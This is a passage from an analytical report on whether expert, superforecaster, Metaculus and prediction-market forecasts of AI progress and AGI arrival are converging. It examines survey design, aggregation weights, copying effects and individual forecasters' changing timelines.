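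Taking part in a survey can also change what people think, which researchers call panel conditioning. Kim and Binder, in *Learning-through-Survey in Inflation Expectations* (2023), found that households taking part again generally expected lower inflation than first-timers and were less uncertain about it, particularly if they had been very unsure at first. They may have started paying attention to inflation because someone kept asking them about it. *What's Happening with Inflation Expectations* (2025) reports a difference of about two percentage points between people's first and third answers in a monthly survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and advises using only their first answers.

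AI experts already follow AI, so the effect on their forecasts should be smaller. But LEAP also asks them about drug sales, electricity and ride-hailing, which few of them can know well. The institute shows every panelist the same background information and historical figures, publishes the results, and plans to let participants compare their accuracy. A panelist who forecast 60% and then sees a median of 18% may revise downward without learning anything about AI. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that shared information makes the forecasts less independent and could create "echo chambers".

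The institute could check for this by also asking some new recruits a repeated question. If the old members agreed with each other much more than comparable newcomers did, taking part in the panel would be a likely cause.

### Who is on the panel

The institute wanted the kind of experts whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers and authors of top-rated conference papers, prominent economists, people who had worked on leading AI models, and staff of policy institutes. It also accepted qualified colleagues whom invitees recommended. By the time Karger and colleagues published their first results in November 2025, these people had completed at least one of the first three rounds:

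| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 |
| AI industry employees | 76 |
| Economists | 68 |
| AI policy specialists | 119 |
| All experts | 339 |
| Superforecasters | 60 |
| Members of the public | About 1,400 |

Prominent people often ignore surveys, and only 280 (7%) of the 4,013 experts in the institute's enlarged sampling frame completed one. Respondents also differed from the people invited. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of invitees. The main results hardly changed when the institute gave underrepresented groups more weight, but weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured, such as how interesting people find forecasting.

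Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys and can win prizes for accuracy and for well-argued explanations. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. This is much more effort than most surveys get, so improvised answers should be less of a problem than in surveys of conference authors.

The first three rounds covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption. The fourth, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research and development. The fifth, published in February 2026, included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's blog post about that round gives a different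 account from the full report. Good Judgment maintains the list of superforecasters, so it has an obvious interest in the answer.

Later rounds covered security, the economy, robotics and, in April and May 2026, AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) summarizes the ninth round, which included forecasts of catastrophe. The latest published results, from the tenth round, held between June 16 and July 7, 2026, are in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

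Nearly all of these rounds used new questions. The institute planned to start repeating old questions in the panel's second year, and has so far published a comparison for only one of them.

### How far apart the experts were at the start

The nearly even split between individual uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP's early rounds (49% to 51%) is an average, and it varied by question:

| Forecast | Year | Middle half of the pooled forecast | Share due to disagreement |
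|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours that generative AI assists | 2030 | 7% to 35% | 47% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving vehicles | 2027 | 3% to 20% | 47% |
| The same | 2030 | 7% to 46% | 47% |
| Sales of newly approved US drugs that AI helped discover | 2027 | 1% to 7% | 59% |
| The same | 2030 | 2% to 16% | 59% |
| The same | 2040 | 8% to 54% | 52% |

Profession explained very little of this disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. The written explanations show that experts had seen the same products but disagreed about what they implied. One thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five. Another found the progress over roughly the same period immense and drew the opposite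 conclusion. A third called the panel's rapid-progress scenario "unhinged".

The early results also give a warning about how to measure convergence later. For the share of work hours that AI assists, the standard deviation of the pooled forecast was 5.7 percentage points for 2025 and 22 points for 2030. Disagreement accounted for 35% of the variance in the first case and 47% in the second. The standard deviation due to disagreement alone was therefore:

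- for 2025: 5.7 × √0.35 ≈ 3.4 points
- for 2030: 22 × √0.47 ≈ 15 points

The experts were more than four times as far apart about 2030 as about a date only months away. If the institute repeats the 2030 question in mid-2030, the answers will almost certainly be much closer together, because most of the period will be over. People could still disagree as much as ever about the next five years. A fairer test would compare the 2025 forecasts for 2030 with forecasts for 2035 made in 2030.

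### The one question asked twice

In the summer of 2025, the institute asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the political forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level "Technological Richter Scale". Level 7 is for the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, level 8 for the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 for the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. The rise of humans is at level 10. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels. Each person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities, so someone who gave 50% to level 7 and 50% to level 9 would have an expected level of 8.

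The Forecasting Research Institute asked again in April and May 2026. The target date was still 2040, about 14 years away, so the passage of nine months should have narrowed the answers very little. These are the average expected levels among people who answered both times:

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
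| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. But both groups' gaps with the public grew, from 0.32 to 0.64 for superforecasters and from 0.68 to 0.81 for experts.

The movement between experts and superforecasters could partly be chance. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, these shares imply that individual changes have a standard deviation, σ, of about 0.7 to 1.0 level. The standard error of a difference between two groups' average changes is:

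standard error = σ √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The institute's summary doesn't give the size of each group, but no more than about 60 of the 264 can be superforecasters. If there were 204 experts and 60 superforecasters, the gap fell by 0.19 with a standard error of 0.11 to 0.15, which falls short of the usual 95% criterion of about two standard errors. The rise within each group is about three or four standard errors and is much harder to dismiss. So experts and superforecasters came to expect a larger impact, but the evidence that they converged is only suggestive.

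The scale adds some doubt because averaging the answers means treating the step from credit cards to electricity as equal to the step from agriculture to the rise of humans, and nobody knows whether the two are equal. People near the top of the scale also have little room to raise their answers, so a general rise could look like convergence.

### Did the spread inside each group change?

Group averages don't answer this question, and neither do the shares of people who moved. About 40 people rose by more than one level and about 29 fell by more than one, so much of the movement canceled out in the averages. That does rule out a parallel shift in its pure form, in which everybody would have risen by the same few tenths of a level. Whether all this movement brought people together depends on where they started:

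Var(second) = Var(first) + Var(change) + 2 Cov(first, change)

Cov, the covariance, is negative if people who started low tended to rise and people who started high tended to fall. The spread shrinks only if Cov is negative and twice its size is greater than the variance of the changes. In the invented example below, one forecaster in four rises by 2.5 levels and one in four falls by 1.5, but a different pair moves in each case.

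| Forecaster | First answer | Second answer, case 1 | Second answer, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 9.5 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Mean | 7.5 | 7.75 | 7.75 |
| Standard deviation | 1.1 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The average rises by a quarter of a level in both cases, but the spread halves in case 1 and nearly doubles in case 2. LEAP's published shares are consistent with either case.

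Comparing the standard deviations of the two sets of answers is a safer way to tell whether disagreement narrowed than checking only whether the low forecasters rose and the high ones fell. Some people's first answers are unusually low or high because they were careless that day, and their second answers will tend to be closer to the middle. Other people will be careless the second time, so the overall spread may not change. The institute's summary gives neither standard deviation.

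It does give one clue, which is the level each person considered most likely. Among experts who answered twice, the share who chose level 8 grew from 38% to 53%. This looks like convergence, because over half now favor the same level. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 in 2025, with 38%, to level 8 in 2026, with 43%. This is closer to a parallel shift, because the share who chose the most common level grew only slightly.

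This clue is limited because a person who moves from 34% on level 7 and 33% on level 8 to 33% and 34% counts as a switch, despite hardly changing their mind. The 47% of experts who didn't favor level 8 in 2026 could also have spread further apart than before. Among all experts, including those who answered only once, the average forecast mostly shifted out of the lower levels. The average chance of level 8 or higher rose from 63% in 2025 to 70% in 2026, while the chance of level 9 or higher rose only from 32% to 35%.

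### Forecasting what colleagues will say

The spring 2026 round also produced LEAP's first forecast of AGI. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, and both groups thought it 80% likely that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition quoted earlier uses the 90th-percentile professional, judged by 2025 performance, as the threshold. A footnote in the institute's summary instead describes the milestone as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which sounds harder.

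Nobody can tell from one round of answers whether these dates are converging. Some of the panel's shorter-term forecasts already looked doubtful while the survey was open. The research group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long a human expert would need to do them. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, the best system would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. People who answered before and after that date had different evidence, so part of the spread in a single round may come from when they answered.

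A more basic complication is that the AGI question is about when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the answer depends on the panel's judgment as well as on AI. An earlier question of this kind caused a dispute. In the first round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each as the best match at the end of that year. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute's report then presented as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of rapid progress.

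The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that the institute had confused three questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The two questions can have different answers even for someone who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. If it happens, the panel has a 90% chance of recognizing it, and if it doesn't, the panel has a 20% chance of choosing "rapid" anyway. The answer to the second question, how likely the panel is to choose "rapid", is then 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or about 36%.

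The best answer to the third question, the one the institute asked, also depends on how the institute scores it. Suppose the same forecaster expects 85% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The best answer is the probability-weighted average, about 35%, if the penalty is the square of the error, but 20%, the more likely outcome, if the penalty is the size of the error. The institute used squared errors, but few panelists probably did this calculation. The scenario descriptions ran to several pages, and one superforecaster later admitted having misread the question.

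The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid", and made the same change to its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Its researchers defended the format by arguing that experts may never agree on which scenario came true, which would make a direct question about progress impossible to score. They also argued that readers have more reason to trust the panel's collective judgment than any one member's, so it is useful to know what that judgment will be. They added that the question was one of many and that their main findings didn't depend on it, which titotal accepted.

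Both sides have a point. titotal proposes asking people directly how likely rapid progress is, then asking a second question about the panel that the institute can score, which would address most of both sides' concerns. The direct question is essential for studying disagreement, because questions about the panel have everyone predicting the same group of people and can hide their differences. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will be rapid but expects only 40% of colleagues to say so, while another is sure that it will be slow but expects 40% to wrongly predict rapid progress. Both would answer 40% despite disagreeing completely about AI.

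The AGI question avoids part of this problem because it includes a detailed definition and panelists answer it with a probability and a date instead of a share of panelists. But someone who expects AGI in 2035 and thinks colleagues will take five years to accept it should still answer 2040. If panelists became quicker to recognize AGI, the forecast dates could move earlier without anyone changing their view of the technology.

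Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the reporting error, also objected that even the slowest of the three scenarios included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists who expect less progress than that have to choose "slow" along with those who expect exactly that, so the question can't measure their disagreement.

### Agreeing on speed and disagreeing on effects

Even if future rounds show the panel converging on how fast AI will progress, much of the disagreement about the economy would probably remain. In the 2026 study of AI and the American economy described earlier, most of the experts' long-run disagreement was about what highly capable AI would do.

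Similar arguments arose in the tenth LEAP round, where panelists forecast annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert predicted 1.65 million deaths if AI progress by 2030 is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that many forecasters doubted AI-discovered treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Others thought AI might relieve the poverty, a disagreement that learning the speed of AI progress would not settle.

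A panel can track the two kinds of disagreement separately if it repeats questions that specify a scenario. In the example from the section on measurement, forecaster A gives rapid progress a 60% chance and expects it to bring 7% economic growth, while forecaster B gives it a 20% chance and expects 3% growth. Both expect 2% growth without rapid progress. Suppose new evidence moves both to a 40% chance of rapid progress, and neither changes their growth forecast for either scenario.

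| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall growth forecast, before | 5.0% | 2.2% | 2.8 points |
| Overall growth forecast, after | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.6 points |
| Growth forecast if progress is rapid, before and after | 7.0% | 3.0% | 4.0 points |

If the panel repeated only the question about overall growth, the gap would shrink by more than 40% because the pair had settled their difference about speed, and readers could wrongly conclude that the two were coming to agree about AI's economic effects. LEAP's ninth and tenth rounds already include many questions with scenarios attached. If the institute asks the same people these questions again, it can report both gaps, along with the spread of individual answers that is missing from its first comparison.

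## What forecasting platforms record

Forecasting platforms offer a much denser record than LEAP's single repeated question. Metaculus users have been forecasting the arrival of AGI since 2020 and can revise their answers on any day. But the group whose forecasts produce the displayed date keeps changing, and nearly all of its members can see what the others think before they answer.

### From many forecasts to one date

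Metaculus users forecast a date by moving sliders to draw a probability curve. The curve can have up to five peaks, so someone who expects AGI either very soon or much later can show both possibilities. Users can also assign some probability to dates after the end of the scale.

Metaculus' *FAQ* explains how the site combines these curves into a community forecast. It keeps each user's latest forecast, ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the newer ones more weight. The forecast with rank n gets a weight proportional to:

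w(n) = e^√n

This formula gives recent forecasts much more weight. If a question has 1,900 standing forecasts, the newest 60 carry about half the total weight and the newest 190 carry about nine-tenths. The site displays the median of the combined curve, followed by the range from its 25th to 75th percentile.

The weighting suits its purpose, because a forecast from 2021 is a poor guide to what its author thinks today, but it makes the band a bad measure of disagreement. Suppose 100 people have forecast a question. The 60 with the oldest forecasts all expect AGI around 2060, and the 40 with the newest all expect it around 2030. The 60 carry only 8% of the weight, so the median and both ends of the band fall around 2030. A visitor sees near-unanimity on that date, even though most of the forecasts are for around 2060. The band can also narrow just because individuals have become more certain,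 as any pooled curve can.

Metaculus automatically withdraws old forecasts, by default after 10% of a question's lifetime. But its two main AGI questions are due to stay open for about 180 years, so under that default a forecast from 2020 would remain active until 2038.

### The two AGI questions

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set a fairly modest target. According to the copy of the criteria in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), a single system must be able to:

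- pass a Turing test (holding a conversation that judges mistake for a human's) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- reach the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages and having trained on fewer than ten SAT exams;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

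The system must also be sufficiently unified to, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. A credible statement from its developers is enough proof. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing decide by majority vote.

The other question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has stricter criteria, which a play-money market of the same name on Manifold reproduces. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it. It must control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car. It must also average 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark. APPS came out in 2021, after the question opened, so the earliest forecasters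 must have been answering a different version.

### Six years of forecasts

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI: median | Middle half | General AI: median | Middle half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – | Not yet open | – |
| Later in 2020 | 2032 | – | About 2070 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | – | – |
| April 2022 | Nov 2032 | From 2026 | 2045 | 2032 to 2067 |
| 2023 | Jan 2026 | – | Oct 2031 | – |
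| Around the start of 2024 | Apr 2026 | – | Jan 2031 | – |
| February 2025 | – | – | Apr 2030 | Oct 2026 to Apr 2038 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | Dec 2025 to May 2030 | – | – |
| October 2025 | Oct 2027 | – | Jun 2033 | Oct 2028 to Jun 2045 |
| June 2026 | Jun 2028 | Nov 2026 to Mar 2032 | Feb 2033 | Mar 2029 to Jun 2041 |
| July to October 2026 | Sep 2027 | Sep 2026 to Nov 2029 | Nov 2030 | Mar 2028 to Oct 2036 |

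The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Metaculus itself. Users and journalists recorded some of the figures for earlier years. For example, the April 2022 quartiles are in a reply to *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* (2022), and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the medians for 2023.

Both medians are far earlier than they were in 2020, but most of the change had happened by 2023. Since then, the median for general AI has moved from October 2031 to November 2030, after reaching 2033 in between. In 2023, the community's median for weakly general AI was January 2026. That date passed with the question still open, and the median is now more than a year and a half later than it was in 2023.

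For general AI, the quartiles are complete enough to measure the spread, both in years and as a ratio of the time remaining.

| Date of reading | Years to the lower quartile | Years to the upper quartile | Gap in years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 10.2 | 45.2 | 35 | 4.4 |
| February 2025 | 1.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| October 2025 | 3.0 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 6.6 |
| June 2026 | 2.8 | 15.0 | 12.2 | 5.4 |
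| July to October 2026 | About 1.6 | About 10 | 8.6 | 6 to 7 |

Since 2022, the band has narrowed by three-quarters when measured in years, but the ratio between its ends has grown. Both measures fell together only from October 2025 to June 2026, and the ratio rose again soon afterward. Some of the rise in the ratio is automatic, because the dates are now closer. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea that the community has converged, and they describe a pooled curve in any case.

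The band for the weakly general AI question is only about three years wide, down from more than five in June 2026. Its ratio is no longer useful because the lower quartile in the latest reading, September 23, 2026, was at most a few months away when the site displayed it.

### What moved the medians

The weakly general AI median dropped by almost twenty years during 2020, the year OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. The question was only months old, so a few users could have caused much of the drop. The median then drifted back to 2047. In *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), a commenter wondered whether people had lost confidence because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4.

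In April 2022 the median fell from about 2042 to 2036, and a week later it had fallen to November 2032. Google had just announced PaLM, its largest language model at the time. By December 9 the median had reached October 30, 2027, according to the log in *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022).

There is better evidence than timing that one release in that period changed a forecast. In May 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could chat, play Atari games and control a robot arm. A forecaster on the question explained that their main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. After Gato did so, they moved their forecast from 2034 to 2026.

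Most of the other moves have no such testimony to explain them. A commenter on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, a discussion from March 2023, noticed that the long decline seemed to start in December 2021. PaLM, Gato and the other obvious possible causes all came out months later. Another commenter fitted a line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022 and found that the median was moving 16 years earlier each year, a trend that would have put AGI's arrival on October 31, 2023.

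The median forecast for general AI fell from 2041 to 2031 between February 2023 and February 2024. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 may well have been a large part of the reason. The drop of more than two years in the second half of 2026 is harder to attribute to a particular event, because companies now release new models so often that any change in the median will fall close to a release.

### Criteria that have aged

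Forecasters can no longer learn much about how advanced AI is from the exam-style conditions. The remaining uncertainty in the weakly general AI question is largely about whether anyone will run the right tests. The Loebner Prize has ended, few laboratories have a reason to teach their best model a 1984 video game, and an outsider can't easily confirm that a model trained on much of the internet has seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Two people with identical views of AI could therefore give dates years apart because they disagree about whether a company will run the tests or how three judges would rule.

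80,000 Hours considers the general AI question's definition too strict in one respect and too loose in another. It requires a system to assemble a model car, and robotic skill lags behind other abilities, so AI could do most remote office work before it qualifies. But the criteria don't require AI to carry out long projects independently or produce new scientific ideas, so a system could also qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. When OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were current, Longterm Wiki similarly judged them closest to meeting the criteria on language and reasoning and well behind on robotics and coding.

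As AI meets the easier conditions in a forecasting question, the predicted date depends increasingly on the hardest one. Forecasts made in 2021 depended on expected progress in language, programming and robotics, while those made now depend mostly on robotics. Comparing them therefore doesn't show how opinion about AI in general has changed.

### Different people, weak incentives

The formula favors recent forecasts, so new users have a large effect. Between February and October 2025, the general AI question grew from 1,499 forecasters to about 1,800, and its median date moved later by three years. The newest 190 or so forecasts carry nine-tenths of the weight, so the roughly 300 new users alone could account for the entire shift, though existing users were probably revising their forecasts too.

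Commenters raised the issue in 2022, when the dates were falling and new forecasters were arriving. A reply to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* adds that the average forecaster may get worse as a question becomes popular. The post itself points out that the gap between the two AGI dates didn't match the community's answer to a third question, on how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence. The latest reading has a similar mismatch. The median answer to the third question is now 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Even one consistent person's medians don't have to add up in this way. Part of the mismatch may also come from different people answering, since only 357 have answered the third question, compared with about 1,800 and 1,900 for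 the other two.

The crowd as a whole is also unusual. 80,000 Hours thinks Metaculus forecasters are exceptionally interested in AI. It reports that in 2022, 33 superforecasters using the same definition of AGI as Metaculus gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. In April of that year, the Metaculus community gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2032.

Forecasters have little to gain from keeping a distant forecast up to date. Metaculus compares each user's accuracy with chance (the Baseline score) and with other users' accuracy (the Peer score), but it can't calculate either score until the question resolves. It counts long questions toward medals that cover longer periods, which helps when a question lasts a few years. But a user who wants a medal would do better to spend time on next month's election than on a question that might resolve in 2045.

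### Copying

An uninformed user can get a respectable score by copying the community's forecast, and such copying makes forecasters look more united than they are. The forecaster who reacted strongly to Gato admitted to deferring somewhat to the community.

Suppose everyone submits a mixture of their own view and the displayed median:

submitted date = (1 − λ) × own date + λ × displayed median

The standard deviation of the submitted dates is then (1 − λ) times that of the private dates. If λ is 0.4 and the private dates have a standard deviation of 10 years, the submitted dates have a standard deviation of 6 years. An increase in λ would narrow the spread of submitted dates, just as convergence in private views would.

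Copying also slows the response to news. If a development makes everyone privately expect AGI 10 years sooner, the first round of updates moves the median by only 6 years, because each person still gives weight to the old figure. The next round moves it by another 2.4 years and the one after that by about 1. An observer who sees these successive shifts in the same direction might look for a separate cause for each.

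Metaculus tries to limit this by hiding the community forecast for a while after a question opens. An analyst could test for copying by comparing how widely forecasts varied just before and just after the community forecast was revealed. A sudden fall in the spread would suggest copying, although early forecasters may differ from later ones, and news can arrive at the same time. Comparing only people who forecast both before and after the reveal would remove the differences between early and later forecasters.

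Metaculus could test this more cleanly by opening a new AGI question and randomly choosing which newcomers see the community forecast before they submit their own. With 100 people in each group, using the sampling formula given earlier, the standard deviation would have to be about 18% lower among those who saw the forecast for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The site's settings already let users hide the forecast, but comparing those who do with those who don't wouldn't work as well, because people who choose to hide it are probably more independent to begin with.

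To estimate λ directly, Metaculus could show some newcomers today's median and others last month's, with the date clearly marked. If the two medians differ by a year and the groups' average answers differ by 0.3 years, λ is about 0.3. To find out whether copying makes forecasts worse, Metaculus would have to run the same experiment on questions that resolve within months and check which group was more accurate.

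### Prices instead of forecasts

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a rough probability. In April 2026, Manifold's market on the general AI criteria gave an expected year of 2036, while the Metaculus median was 2033 in both February and June.

Manifold and Metaculus don't necessarily disagree, because Manifold's figure is a mean, and a few very late dates pull a mean later than a median. In June, the upper quartile of the Metaculus curve was eight years after its 2033 median and the lower quartile only four years before, so its mean would also have been later than 2033. The Manifold market had only 23 traders, too few to infer much about what people think.

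Distant questions discourage traders because their money is tied up until the question resolves. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes the result as fewer trades and less accurate prices. Suppose a real-money contract pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then, and a trader who thinks this 60% likely could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth 1 / 1.04¹⁰, or about 68 cents, today. The trader will therefore pay at most 0.60 × 68 = 41 cents for "yes" and 0.40 × 68 = 27 cents for "no". Since "no" costs 27 cents when "yes" costs 73, the price of "yes" can move anywhere between 41 and 73 cents without giving this trader a reason to buy either side and correct it.

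The problem is worse for unlikely events. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance by the deadline would pay up to 64 cents for "no", so they wouldn't bet against it until "yes" cost more than 36 cents. The real-money platforms Kalshi and Polymarket have started paying interest on some positions to deal with this. Polymarket introduced a 4% annual rate on certain long-term political markets in September 2025. If the interest matches what traders could earn elsewhere, the dead zone disappears. If they could earn 7%, a 4% payment would still leave a dead zone about 25 points wide over ten years. Manifold's traders give up no real interest, but they can't use play money tied up in a distant market to bet on one that resolves sooner.

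Wording affects prices too. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* stood at 29% in March 2025. That was close to the Metaculus forecast four months later, which gave a 25% chance by December 28, 2025. But Manifold's terms also required industry experts to agree that the milestone had been reached. One trader refused to bet because they considered such experts biased. Another bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. As with LEAP's question about its own panel's verdict, the price of such a contract depends on guesses about the judges as well as about AI. A trader who trusted the experts completely and gave the milestone a 29% chance would value the contract at 29 cents. A trader who gave the milestone a 40% chance would arrive at the same price if they expected experts to recognize it 60% of the time and allowed an 8% chance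 that experts would declare it reached when it hadn't been.

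## What named forecasters have said over time

Metaculus forecasts come from a group whose members keep changing, whereas the dates a named forecaster has published over the years all come from one person. If that person's date moves, either they have changed their mind or the date now refers to something else, and the main difficulty is telling which.

An analyst using public predictions as data should choose the forecasters before looking at their recent statements, to avoid picking people who happen to have moved closer together. Each entry should record the statement's date and wording, the milestone and how the forecaster defined it, any conditions, and the kind of figure, since a median, a most likely year and "within five years" mean different things. The source should be the forecaster's own writing or a transcript. The analyst then compares each person's statements about the same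 milestone over time, and leaves a gap where someone has said nothing, because silence doesn't show that a view is unchanged.

### An early collection

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the best-known early analysis of such statements, *How We're Predicting AI*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of the 95 to a single year. They used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and left the date unchanged if a forecaster had predicted only partial AI or had predicted superintelligence.

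More than a third of the predictions Armstrong and Sotala examined put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. They found no support for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates.

That last finding was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace pointed out that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people working specifically on AGI tended to expect it sooner than other AI researchers did.

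The collection can't show whether anyone changed their mind, because most of the predictors appear only once. An analyst would need people who have made repeated predictions over time.

### Two colleagues since 2021

Few people have published as many dates for AGI as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. Both work at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists each man's median date over several years, with the original quotations. The last two columns below are calculated from those medians, treating a bare year as the middle of that year.

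| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years | Ratio of waiting times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 | 4.9 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 | 4.0 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 | 4.1 |
| Around the start of 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 | 3.0 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 | 1.9 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 | 2.1 |
| January 2026 | Dec 2030 | Jan 2035 | 4 | 1.8 |

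The gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's medians shrank both in years and as a ratio, unlike the spread in the Metaculus quartiles and the pooled survey curves. Lifland's median moved about 25 years earlier, while Kokotajlo's ended up about a year later than it began.

The forecasters' reasons for changing their views make their convergence weaker evidence about AI. Lifland moved his forecast from 2060 to 2050 in 2022 because AI had improved on two benchmarks much faster than he had predicted. But he attributes his move from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". In 2021 he had deliberately discounted such people's views because he thought AI and AI safety attract those who expect AGI soon. Lifland also influenced Kokotajlo, who moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 largely because of an argument that Lifland was developing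 with another colleague. The two now build their forecasting models together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between forecasters who work independently.

The AI Futures Project's list puts Kokotajlo's forecast at 2070 in 2018 and shows it falling from 2050 to 2030 during 2020. But the 2018 and early 2020 dates are guesses based on the chances he gave to human-level AI by 2040, while the November 2020 date was for a "point of no return", after which people could no longer steer events. Some of the 20-year fall probably comes from this change of question. Later entries refer to the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs and to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI designs better AI in an accelerating loop.

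During 2026 the pair's forecasts stopped converging and moved in parallel. Their main milestone for the year was the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, define as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August their medians were November 2027 and January 2030, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Both medians had moved about two years earlier since January and were still about two years apart. But the time remaining until Lifland's median date had gone from about 1.6 times to 2.7 times the time remaining until Kokotajlo's.

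Kokotajlo and Lifland differ much more in their 90% dates than in their medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave a 90% chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

### One forecaster, several dates

News reports have given Kokotajlo's date as 2027, 2028 and 2034. His own posts show where each of these comes from.

| Year | What it referred to |
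|---|---|
| 2027 | Kokotajlo's median for AGI from December 2022 to January 2025, and the most likely single year when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 |
| 2028 | His median for AGI in February and April 2025, for the Automated Coder in April 2026, and for full automation of AI research in August 2026 |
| 2034 | A date for superintelligence that newspapers reported in January 2026, when his median for AGI was December 2030 |

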